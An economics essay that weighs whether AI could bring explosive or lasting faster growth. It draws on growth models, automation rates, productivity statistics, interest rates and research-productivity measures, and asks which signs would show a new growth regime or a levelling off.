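A few years of very fast growth probably don't require explosive technology growth. Automating existing work on a large scale could be enough, as in one of the 2030 scenarios below. The most important of the five assumptions is therefore that automation will be slow. Jones's slides offer some support for it. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 race that showed they could work.

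Moll and Imas have bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their claim is wrong, because the claim puts the limit at 10% and covers up to eight more years.

### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues argue, in reply to the weak-link argument, that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model can be used to estimate how fast it would have to advance.

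Suppose machines take over half of the tasks that people still do. People can then spend twice as long on each of the others. There are also fewer weak links to hold back output, which adds another 35% if σ is 0.3, so output can rise about 2.7-fold. If machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks every year, and people improve at a rate h at the tasks they keep, then

growth in output per person ≈ h + x / (1 − σ)

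This holds as long as machines improve fast enough to keep capital's share of income from rising. In the past, h and all other influences roughly cancelled out, so x/(1−σ) alone gives a fair estimate of growth, shown in the table.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4% (the computer industry) | 5% | 5.7% | 8% |
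| 8% | 10% | 11.4% | 16% |

Double-digit growth would need automation four or five times as fast as in the past if σ is 0.2 or 0.3, and about three times as fast if it is 0.5. Automation would have to be that fast across the whole economy, including manual tasks.

For growth to keep accelerating by itself, automation must also be fast compared with the growth that pays for it. If g is the growth rate of total output, the condition is

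(h + x / (1 − σ)) / g > 1

The left side is approximately the loop's strength. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5% and g at 3%. With σ = 0.3, x must be above 1.75% a year, slightly more than the historical 1.7%. If growth doubled to 6%, x would have to be about 3.9% to keep the loop going. Machines therefore have to remove weak links faster as growth rises, but weak links do not set a fixed limit on growth.

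Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly argue that automation will be much faster than in the past. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots that can do general work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. After that, σ would hardly matter for human labour, since people would no longer be the weak links, though energy might be. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. The objection is coherent, but it depends on the forecast about robots. The post's main evidence is that AI can complete ever longer software tasks, and applying that trend to physical work is a guess.

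The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for treating ideas as one stock that improves every task, whereas firms would aim their research at whichever tasks hold them back. Its other criticisms are that the model does not separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself, and that a better machine may help a person do a weak-link task without replacing the person.

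Research can in principle be aimed at scarce tasks, since they earn high returns. But firms have had that incentive for a century, and the historical automation rate already reflects their response. The missing feedback inside AI research is a more serious gap. If AI research accelerates on its own, x could rise without a matching rise in the rest of the economy, and calibrating to past data would not reveal this.

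The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best available measure of how fast AI is learning to replace paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of projects that still needed a person therefore fell by about 40% in thirteen months, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The comparable share for the whole economy has fallen by 1.7% a year since 1950.

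The comparison is biased in AI's favor, because the index measures what AI can do, whether or not anyone hires it, while the 1.7% is an estimate of what machines actually do. The index also leaves out physical work, and its freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished product, unlike much office work. A client who hires an agent that succeeds four times in ten must still check every result. On the other hand, the index doesn't count projects where AI does most of the work and a person finishes the job.

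### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model separates what AI can do from how much people use it. The paper describes three possible paths for the US economy and gives no probabilities for them. Jones also co-wrote the weak-links paper, and the new model has weak links too, with σ = 0.5.

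The table gives the assumptions for 2030, then the results. "Tasks" means the work that people did in 2024, before AI spread.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
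| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. The productivity gain for the economy is roughly labour's 60% share of income, multiplied by the figures in the first two rows and by the gain on each task (in logarithms). Between the modest and the extreme scenario, AI's reach rises 2.5-fold, its use threefold and the gain on each task about 2.7-fold, which together multiply the productivity gain by twenty. AI raises GDP more than productivity because firms also build more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

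All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimate that AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. Use must triple by 2030 in the modest scenario and rise about 21-fold in the extreme one. Counting only the work AI does alone, AI takes over about 0.4%, 2.4% and 8.6% of the remaining human tasks each year in the three scenarios, in addition to ordinary automation. The extreme scenario therefore requires about five times the historical speed of automation. Growth in that scenario averages about 10% a year from mid-2026, less than the simple formula would give for that speed, because the tasks AI takes over become cheaper but not free.

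Faster research adds very little to growth in the model by Korinek and colleagues. They let the research budget rise with GDP, but ideas accumulate slowly. With a β near 3, even a permanent 32% rise in research would eventually raise technology by only about 10%. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% higher by 2030. They also set the pace of AI progress by assumption, so better research does not make AI more capable. They say the effect they find for research is probably a lower bound, and that the model cannot produce explosive growth.

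The 15.4% growth rate therefore comes from AI spreading quickly through existing work, not from a feedback loop in which AI automates research. The model leaves out advanced robots, so AI can reach at most the 62% of jobs that are cognitive. Once AI had spread through those jobs, growth would fall back unless AI kept getting better at each task or robots took over physical work. A few years of 15% growth could be a very large one-time rise in the level of output, without a lasting rise in the growth rate.

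In that scenario Moll and Imas would narrowly lose their bet. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme case as more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technology. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will do by 2030. The median answers imply results close to the substantial scenario, but they are evidence only of public expectations.

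### What the disagreement turns on

Forecasts differ mostly because they assume different speeds at which machines take over human work across the economy. In the table above, raising that speed from 1.7% to 8% a year adds 8 to 13 percentage points to growth. The speed depends on what AI can do, how widely firms use it, and whether robots can do physical jobs. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI's ability to do remote work is no longer the slow part. Adoption by firms and progress in robotics are much harder to predict, and Moll and Imas's case depends largely on them.

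The elasticity σ has a smaller effect at a given speed. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth by 60%, which is little more than one percentage point at the historical speed. The elasticity matters more when only part of the economy improves. Unlimited cognitive work is worth 11% of GDP if σ is 0.2 and 50% if σ is 0.5, before displaced workers find other jobs. Researchers have estimated σ only from periods when machines could replace people in a limited range of tasks.

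Whether faster growth lasts beyond a few years depends most on how much the automation rate rises when output and research rise. Jones and Tonetti infer this response from the past, and their estimates of the loop's strength range from 0.95 to 2.06, depending on whether the whole economy or the computer industry is the better guide. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out, and Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to make the historical estimate obsolete. The response is also the hardest of these quantities to observe, because a burst of adoption would raise the automation rate for a while even without any feedback into research.

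## What would show that a new growth regime has begun

A growth regime is a set of relationships between technology, population and income, so a new one begins when those relationships change. Since the demographic transition, the size of an economy has had little effect on how fast incomes grow. The American economy is about a thousand times larger than it was in 1820, but Roodman notes that US income per person has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year since then.

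If output could buy machine researchers, growth would again depend on the size of the economy. The main sign of a new regime is therefore a growth rate of output per person that keeps rising as the economy gets larger, while the number of human researchers stays the same. If the growth rate rises because more people do research, the old relationships still hold. If it jumps once and then stops rising, AI may only be spreading through existing work, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030.

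One year of fast growth is weak evidence of a new growth regime. Between 2002 and 2024, US output grew by more than 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. The housing bubble was starting in 2004, and the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession in 2021. Fast growth can also last for most of a decade and then fade. Output per hour in US business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, during the computer and internet boom, and then by only 1.5% a year until 2022.

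### How long detection takes

Suppose income per person has grown by 2% a year on average, and growth in a single year typically differs from the average by about 2 percentage points (a standard deviation of 2). Averaging over more years reduces this noise. The typical error of an average over n years is 2/√n points. By a common rule of thumb, a change is real if the new average is at least two such errors away from the old one, which gives

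years needed = (4 / rise in growth, in points)²

The table applies this rule, and also shows the result if growth varied by only 0.8 points.

| New growth rate | Years needed if growth varies by 2 points | Years needed if growth varies by 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 | 10 |
| 3% | 16 | 3 |
| 4% | 4 | 1 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 |

Two points is about right for the United States, where the standard deviation of annual GDP growth was about 1.8 points from 2002 to 2024 in the official figures. Without the crisis years 2009, 2020 and 2021, it was about 0.8. In a calm decade, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% could therefore be visible after three years, but a single deep recession would hide it for much longer.

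These times are optimistic. After 16 years, an economy whose true growth rate is 3% would pass the test only about half the time, because its measured average could easily fall just below the threshold. Detecting the change nine times out of ten would take about 43 years, or five years if growth jumped to 5%. Economists who repeat the test every year will also get more false alarms than if they ran it once.

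Accelerating growth takes longer to detect than a higher average growth rate. If growth rose by half a percentage point every year, the average would look unusually high after about seven years, but the upward trend within the new data would be clear only after about nine, when growth would already be above 6%. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, detection would take more than a century by the same calculation. Their faster version starts at 4.7% and would stand out within two or three years.

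Automated research might also only keep growth steady after the number of human researchers stops rising. With a β of 3.1 and constant research effort, technology growth that starts at 2% would average about 1.2% over the next 25 years. It would take roughly those 25 years to distinguish this slowdown from steady 2% growth, so the feedback between output and ideas could be working again for a generation before the growth figures proved it.

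More specialised methods are faster than the rule above. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a model that estimates the chance that productivity is in a high-growth rather than a low-growth period. The model detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, but its task is easier because it only distinguishes between two familiar kinds of period. In early 2025 it estimated a 41% chance of a high-growth period. Even a correct detection would not establish a new growth regime, since the high-growth period that began in 1997 lasted only eight years.

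### Productivity growth

Productivity is the most obvious place to look, since better technology lets people produce more per hour. The table compares recent US figures with earlier periods. Some figures cover all business and others leave out farms, but the two measures usually move together.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% |
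| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Early 2023 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9% |

The newest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 4.9% quarterly rate is the highest since 2020, but the agency first estimated it at 3.6%. It also revised growth over the whole year up from 2.1% to 2.4%. Recent growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s and close to the average since 1947.

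The choice of measure also matters. Over the same year, output per hour rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Someone who looked only at the corporate figure might think that a new regime had begun.

Output per hour can rise without better technology if workers have more machines, which economists call capital deepening. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that capital investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5% annual growth since 2023. That is nearly double their earlier contribution, so they explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point increase in the growth rate. The remaining 0.4 points could include better technology, but this calculation doesn't show that AI is the cause.

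CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that firms can also raise output per hour by cutting hours, as they do after a downturn when they shed workers they had kept on but did not need. This doesn't explain the third quarter of 2026, when output rose and hours stayed the same. But total output is growing at an ordinary pace. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reported growth of 2.1% over the year to the second quarter, about equal to the San Francisco Fed's estimate of the long-run trend.

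Total factor productivity is a better guide than output per hour, because its growth is the output growth left after allowing for growth in both labour and capital. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) compared the two measures in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* and found no strong evidence yet of a shift to fast growth. They are cautiously optimistic, because signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s before productivity surged.

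The timing of the pickup also counts against AI as its main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, which spread only after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, and they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

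Other economists come to similar conclusions. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that AI accounts for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% rise in US productivity since 2019, according to Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. He expects growth of around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. He was speaking in July, so this may have changed in the third quarter.

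If AI starts to raise productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. In the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) treats this as a possible early effect of AI. The sector had already averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so the rise was only about six points above that average. The sector produces roughly 5% to 6% of US output, so those six points add about a third of a point to national growth. Some of the rise may also come from capital deepening, since data centres need few workers and a lot of equipment.

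In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) recommend watching the gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. By mid-2026, productivity was growing faster in the more exposed industries, but this had been true for years and the gap had not clearly widened. A lasting increase in the gap would be better evidence than a strong national figure, because a recovery or an investment boom would be less likely to widen the gap.

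The statistics could also miss a real change. Firms that are learning to use AI may put in extra hours before they produce more. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains from it. US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, and *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* found that indirect estimates of its effect were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

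### Nordhaus's tests of acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a new growth regime in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and asked which economic figures would change as growth approached that rate. In his model, firms use labour and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), this capital earns a growing share of income and growth accelerates. If they can't, even very fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth.

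In his example, the number of workers is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

The table gives his six main tests, using US data up to between 2012 and 2014.

| What should happen if growth is about to accelerate | What Nordhaus found | Result |
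|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | total factor productivity grew about 1.3% a year, with a slight downward trend | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | the fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | the ratio fell slowly | negative |
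| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% | positive |
| Wages grow faster | growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | negative |

A seventh test, of whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the products of fast-improving industries, was also negative. Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that capital would not reach the 80% level for about a century. He concluded that a singularity was not near. Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021.

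He also considered whether official statistics were missing the benefits of new technology. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. If the statistics missed ten percentage points of productivity growth a year in those products, they would understate total growth by 0.25 percentage points, which is too little to hide an acceleration. (The 2015 paper gives 0.025, apparently an arithmetic error.)

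The tests measure whether machines are replacing workers in production, not whether they are speeding up research, so they give limited evidence of whether AI restores the feedback between output and ideas. Robin Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. A feedback loop of automated research could therefore run in laboratories for years without changing most of the figures the tests use.

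### The share of income going to capital

Capital's share of income should rise if machines take over people's work, because the income from that work goes to the machines' owners. This was one of Nordhaus's two positive tests, and the trend has continued. US workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The other 47.3% went to profits, rents, interest and similar income. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take about 70 years to reach 80%.

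A rising capital share has several possible causes. Nordhaus mentions rising housing income and measurement errors, and firms with more power to raise prices would also keep more of their revenue as profit. Profits per unit of output in nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is too fast to be plausibly explained by machines replacing workers.

A capital share rising by several points a year would be good evidence that machines are replacing people across the economy. A stable share doesn't help much in predicting whether growth is about to accelerate, because spending may shift to the tasks that limit output and still need people, keeping the share flat even as growth speeds up.

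### Machines' share of research spending

If the research-automation loop is working, spending on AI researchers should grow as a share of all research spending, and total research effort should keep rising after the number of human researchers stops growing.

As AI gets cheaper, its share of research spending could rise or fall, depending on how well it replaces people. Suppose AI takes 10% of a research budget and the cost of its work falls tenfold. If people and AI are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, firms buy so much more AI work that its share rises to about 53%. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, its share falls to about 3%, because the savings go to scarce human work. A share that rises while the price falls would be direct evidence that machines can supply the research effort that population growth used to supply.

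The test has to include the price of machines, because spending can also rise when they become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues report that the AI boom has pushed up the price of memory chips. The test also has to count spending on computers for experiments separately, since a laboratory may buy them so that the same human researchers can run more experiments.

Nobody publishes this figure for the whole economy. The series that Soto and colleagues collected include investment in computers and data centres, but they don't separate research from other uses. A survey could ask firms how much of their research spending goes to staff, to AI that does research, and to experiments. Inside AI companies, the corresponding test is whether a one-point gain in capability raises research productivity by about 15%.

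### What interest rates predict

The signs described so far appear after growth has begun to change. Interest rates could give an earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expectations of very fast growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now, so lenders can charge more. Expectations that AI will cause human extinction should raise rates too, because people would see little reason to save.

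In the standard theory, leaving extinction aside,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience adds 1 percentage point to the real interest rate and θ = 1, the rate is 3% when expected growth is 2% and 11% when expected growth is 10%.

The table applies these numbers to a bond that pays out in 30 years. Investors expect 2% growth for the first ten years, with some chance that growth then rises to 10% for the other twenty.

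| Chance of 10% growth | Real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| certain | 8.3% |

As explosive growth becomes more likely, long-term interest rates rise slowly at first because a long-term bond is worth most to people if growth stays slow and they remain relatively poor. Investors price the bond mainly for that case. Low long-term rates therefore show that investors don't consider explosive growth likely soon, but they are compatible with a 10% chance of it.

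Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or investors are badly underestimating it. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds have since risen from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025, which is still a normal level. Government borrowing, or companies borrowing to build data centres, could also cause a one-point rise. Yields on ordinary bonds are even harder to interpret because they also include expected inflation, and US consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to July 2026.

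*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them later, as the theory assumes. But if it led to new goods, such as treatments that extend healthy life, people might want to save to afford them. Expectations of fast growth would then raise interest rates by less, or not at all. So low rates would not prove that a new regime is far off. A sharp rise in inflation-protected yields, without a matching rise in public debt or investment, would still be informative.

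### How to count ideas

The most direct sign of a research-automation loop would be a rise in the number of new ideas per human researcher. Bloom and colleagues found that this number is falling in the present regime. The test should count only people as researchers. If it included machines, measured research productivity could keep falling even in a new regime, because ideas would still be getting harder to find and machine research would be expanding quickly.

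The number of ideas is harder to measure. AI has recently settled famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes result as an example of AI speeding up research. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of machine work, or about 440 years for a person working full time. In the old regime, nobody could assemble so much research effort at short notice.

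But solved problems are a poor measure of the flow of ideas. Mathematicians built up the stock of famous open problems over a century or more, and AI may be solving the ones that suit it best, so a burst of solutions could end when those run out. Most of these results have no immediate effect on production. It can also be hard to tell how much of an idea came from machines. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

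Paper counts are a worse measure of new ideas. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions, and the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions, publishes all submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Lance Fortnow (2026), a computer scientist, reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theorists wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works.

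Counts of papers, patents or citations fail as evidence for the same reason. They measured ideas reasonably well when each paper took a person months of work, but AI removes the need for that work. Computer-checked proofs solve only part of the problem, because a correct proof can still interest no one.

A reliable measure has to depend on results outside research. Bloom and colleagues used several, including crop yields, the number of transistors on a chip and years of life saved from disease. AI could write many more papers about maize without raising maize yields. For decades these yields have risen at a steady rate only because research effort multiplied. If they kept rising at that rate for ten or fifteen years with no growth in the number of human crop scientists, AI would probably be supplying the additional effort. If yields rose faster each decade, the case for a new regime in farming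 research would be strong.

Patents could still be a useful measure of ideas if economists keep checking them against firm growth, as Fort and colleagues did when they found that firms with more patents grew faster. If AI doubled the number of patents but each one predicted half as much growth, the flow of useful ideas would not have changed. If each patent predicted as much growth as before while patents per human researcher doubled, firms would be getting twice as many useful ideas from each researcher.

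Tests of this kind are slow, because crops need growing seasons and drugs need clinical trials. Chip design and software give results sooner, but AI is most likely to improve research in those fields first, so they would tend to overstate the change in the rest of the economy. Medicine is probably a better guide, because regulators approve drugs only after trials in patients. After decades of falling research productivity, a lasting rise in approvals per human researcher would be hard to explain by AI making writing easier.

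## What would show that AI's effect on growth is levelling off

If AI made the economy 15% larger over ten years and then added nothing more, growth would run about 1.4 points above normal for the whole decade. Many people would take this for a lasting rise in the growth rate. The levelling off would show up in the growth figures only after it had happened.

Other figures could show a levelling off sooner, and the most informative is probably where the money for AI research comes from. Much of it still comes from investors, and their funding reflects what they expect from AI, not what AI has done for output.

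### Three paths with the same first decade

The table shows income per person, starting at 100, on three paths that reach the same level after ten years. Growth rates at each date are in brackets. Without AI, income would grow by 2% a year. On the accelerating path, each doubling of income raises the growth rate by about 41%, close to Roodman's estimate of 46% for world output.

| Year | One-time gain of 15% | Permanently faster growth | Accelerating growth |
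|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (3.4%) | 100 (3.4%) | 100 (3.2%) |
| 5 | 118 (3.4%) | 118 (3.4%) | 118 (3.4%) |
| 10 | 140 (2.0%) | 140 (3.4%) | 140 (3.7%) |
| 15 | 155 (2.0%) | 166 (3.4%) | 170 (4.1%) |
| 20 | 171 (2.0%) | 197 (3.4%) | 211 (4.6%) |
| 30 | 208 (2.0%) | 275 (3.4%) | 351 (6.0%) |

The paths look alike at first because growth depends on how fast a gain is spreading, not on whether another will follow. A firm that installs AI in the ninth year records the same improvement whether or not AI is about to transform its industry again.

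The one-time path drops back to 2% growth after year 10. By the rule of thumb for detecting a change in growth, confirming the drop would take about eight more years with the economy's ordinary ups and downs, or two in a calm decade. Incomes on the other two paths differ by only 7% after twenty years, and telling those paths apart takes between twenty and thirty years from the start.

### Growth that fades while AI improves

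If growth and AI progress slowed together, slower AI progress could be the cause. If growth fell back to 2% while models kept improving, the improvements would no longer be raising output. Either weak links would have begun to limit output, or firms would already have adopted AI wherever it was useful. The internet boom ended this way after 2004, while computers and networks kept improving.

AI is still improving quickly, but US growth has not yet risen far enough to fall back, so this sign can't be checked yet. It may also be hard to interpret later. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from slowing below 2%, and that AI is the latest such idea. If so, AI could be contributing a lot to growth even if the rate stays at 2%.

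Part of the current boost will fade whatever happens to AI, because building data centres raises demand only while spending on them keeps rising. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output. The estimated gain in output was only about 0.3%, because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment was imported, and imports do not count towards US output. The accompanying stock market boom raised demand further, bringing the estimated total to about 0.6%.

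These effects raise the level of output, not its lasting growth rate. If the extra spending stays at 1.6% of output, which it should reach by the end of 2026, the gain from building alone levels off at about 0.45%. If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A slowdown of that size would reflect construction and share prices, so it wouldn't show whether AI had stopped making people more productive. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the estimate and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

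### A shrinking share of spending

As Moll and Imas argue, an industry adds to growth in proportion to its share of spending, so AI's contribution would fade if its share shrank.

The economist Diane Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink if the technology proves transformative (*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the time someone had to work to afford an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of UK output, and printing, which replaced copying manuscripts by hand, is 0.5%, so neither drives growth any more even though the economy depends on both.

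AI's share of spending can rise or fall as its price falls. As with research budgets, the direction depends on how well AI replaces other things. If AI takes 2% of spending and its price falls tenfold, its share drops to about 0.6% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and rises to about 17% with an elasticity of 2.

So far, AI revenue is rising fast as a share of the world economy. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, roughly a thousandth of the world economy, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Revenue growth may have slowed during the year, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but the dates and amounts are uncertain.

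A rising share is still weak evidence against saturation. Computers' share of income in US business also rose in the late 1990s before it fell. AI revenue growth also has to slow at some point. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye, who don't consider that a reasonable forecast. The level at which AI's share stops rising will be more informative than the slowdown itself. If the share peaked near electricity's 2%, that would suggest AI was a useful tool whose contribution to growth was ending. If AI could easily replace cognitive work, which earns about a third of national income, its share should rise far higher.

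### Research that buys less progress

When ideas get harder to find, research spending has to rise faster than results, so some gap between them is normal, but a widening gap is the sign of saturation. One measure of AI's results is the time horizon, the length of software task (judged by how long a person would need) that an AI agent completes half of the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) report in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate, so results kept pace with compute through 2025. If the horizon began to double only once a year while compute grew as before, each additional chip would add less progress.

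Whitfill and colleagues also looked for diminishing returns by comparing smaller and larger models built with the same methods. The time horizon rose steadily with training compute but levelled off slightly among the largest models. Most of the levelling off disappeared when they corrected for the largest models having too little training data for their size. The comparison covers only two families of models, so it is not strong evidence either way.

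The other possible sign is that AI progress slows whenever compute grows more slowly. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows through more training compute or better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. Both sources of progress therefore grow in proportion to compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon does too.

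OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

These dates depend on an assumption that rules out the research-automation loop inside AI companies. In the main version of the model, only experiments improve algorithms, so adding researchers, human or machine, makes no difference. This makes the model a useful benchmark if compute growth slows. If AI progress then slows in proportion, machine researchers are not making up for the missing chips, but if progress holds up, they probably are. Past data cannot settle whether they can, because Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on how well researchers can replace compute.

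Politics might cause the slowdown needed for this test before economics does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### When spending outgrows the economy

Even without opposition, AI research spending cannot keep growing as fast as it has recently. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, or about ninefold and sixteenfold over two years. These figures include compute used to serve customers, and the companies don't publish research spending separately. If research has kept a steady share of the total, research spending has grown about tenfold every two years.

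Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Together they spend about $90 billion a year, roughly 0.27% of US output. The table shows when the total would pass three levels if it grew tenfold every two years while US output grew by 2% a year. The second row assumes that half of the money goes to research.

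| Starting point in late 2026 | 3.6% of US output | 10% of US output | All US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion (all compute) | early 2029 | around the end of 2029 | around the start of 2032 |
| $45 billion (research only) | late 2029 | mid-2030 | late 2032 |

In a projection described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the whole AI build-out costs an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. It is hard to imagine two companies spending 10% of US output on compute, so the present pace of growth in spending should end by about 2030.

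Halving the starting figure would delay the date by only seven months. The leading AI developers could also take over compute that others use now. Epoch AI estimates that they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would allow perhaps one more doubling or slightly more, which would last less than a year at this pace.

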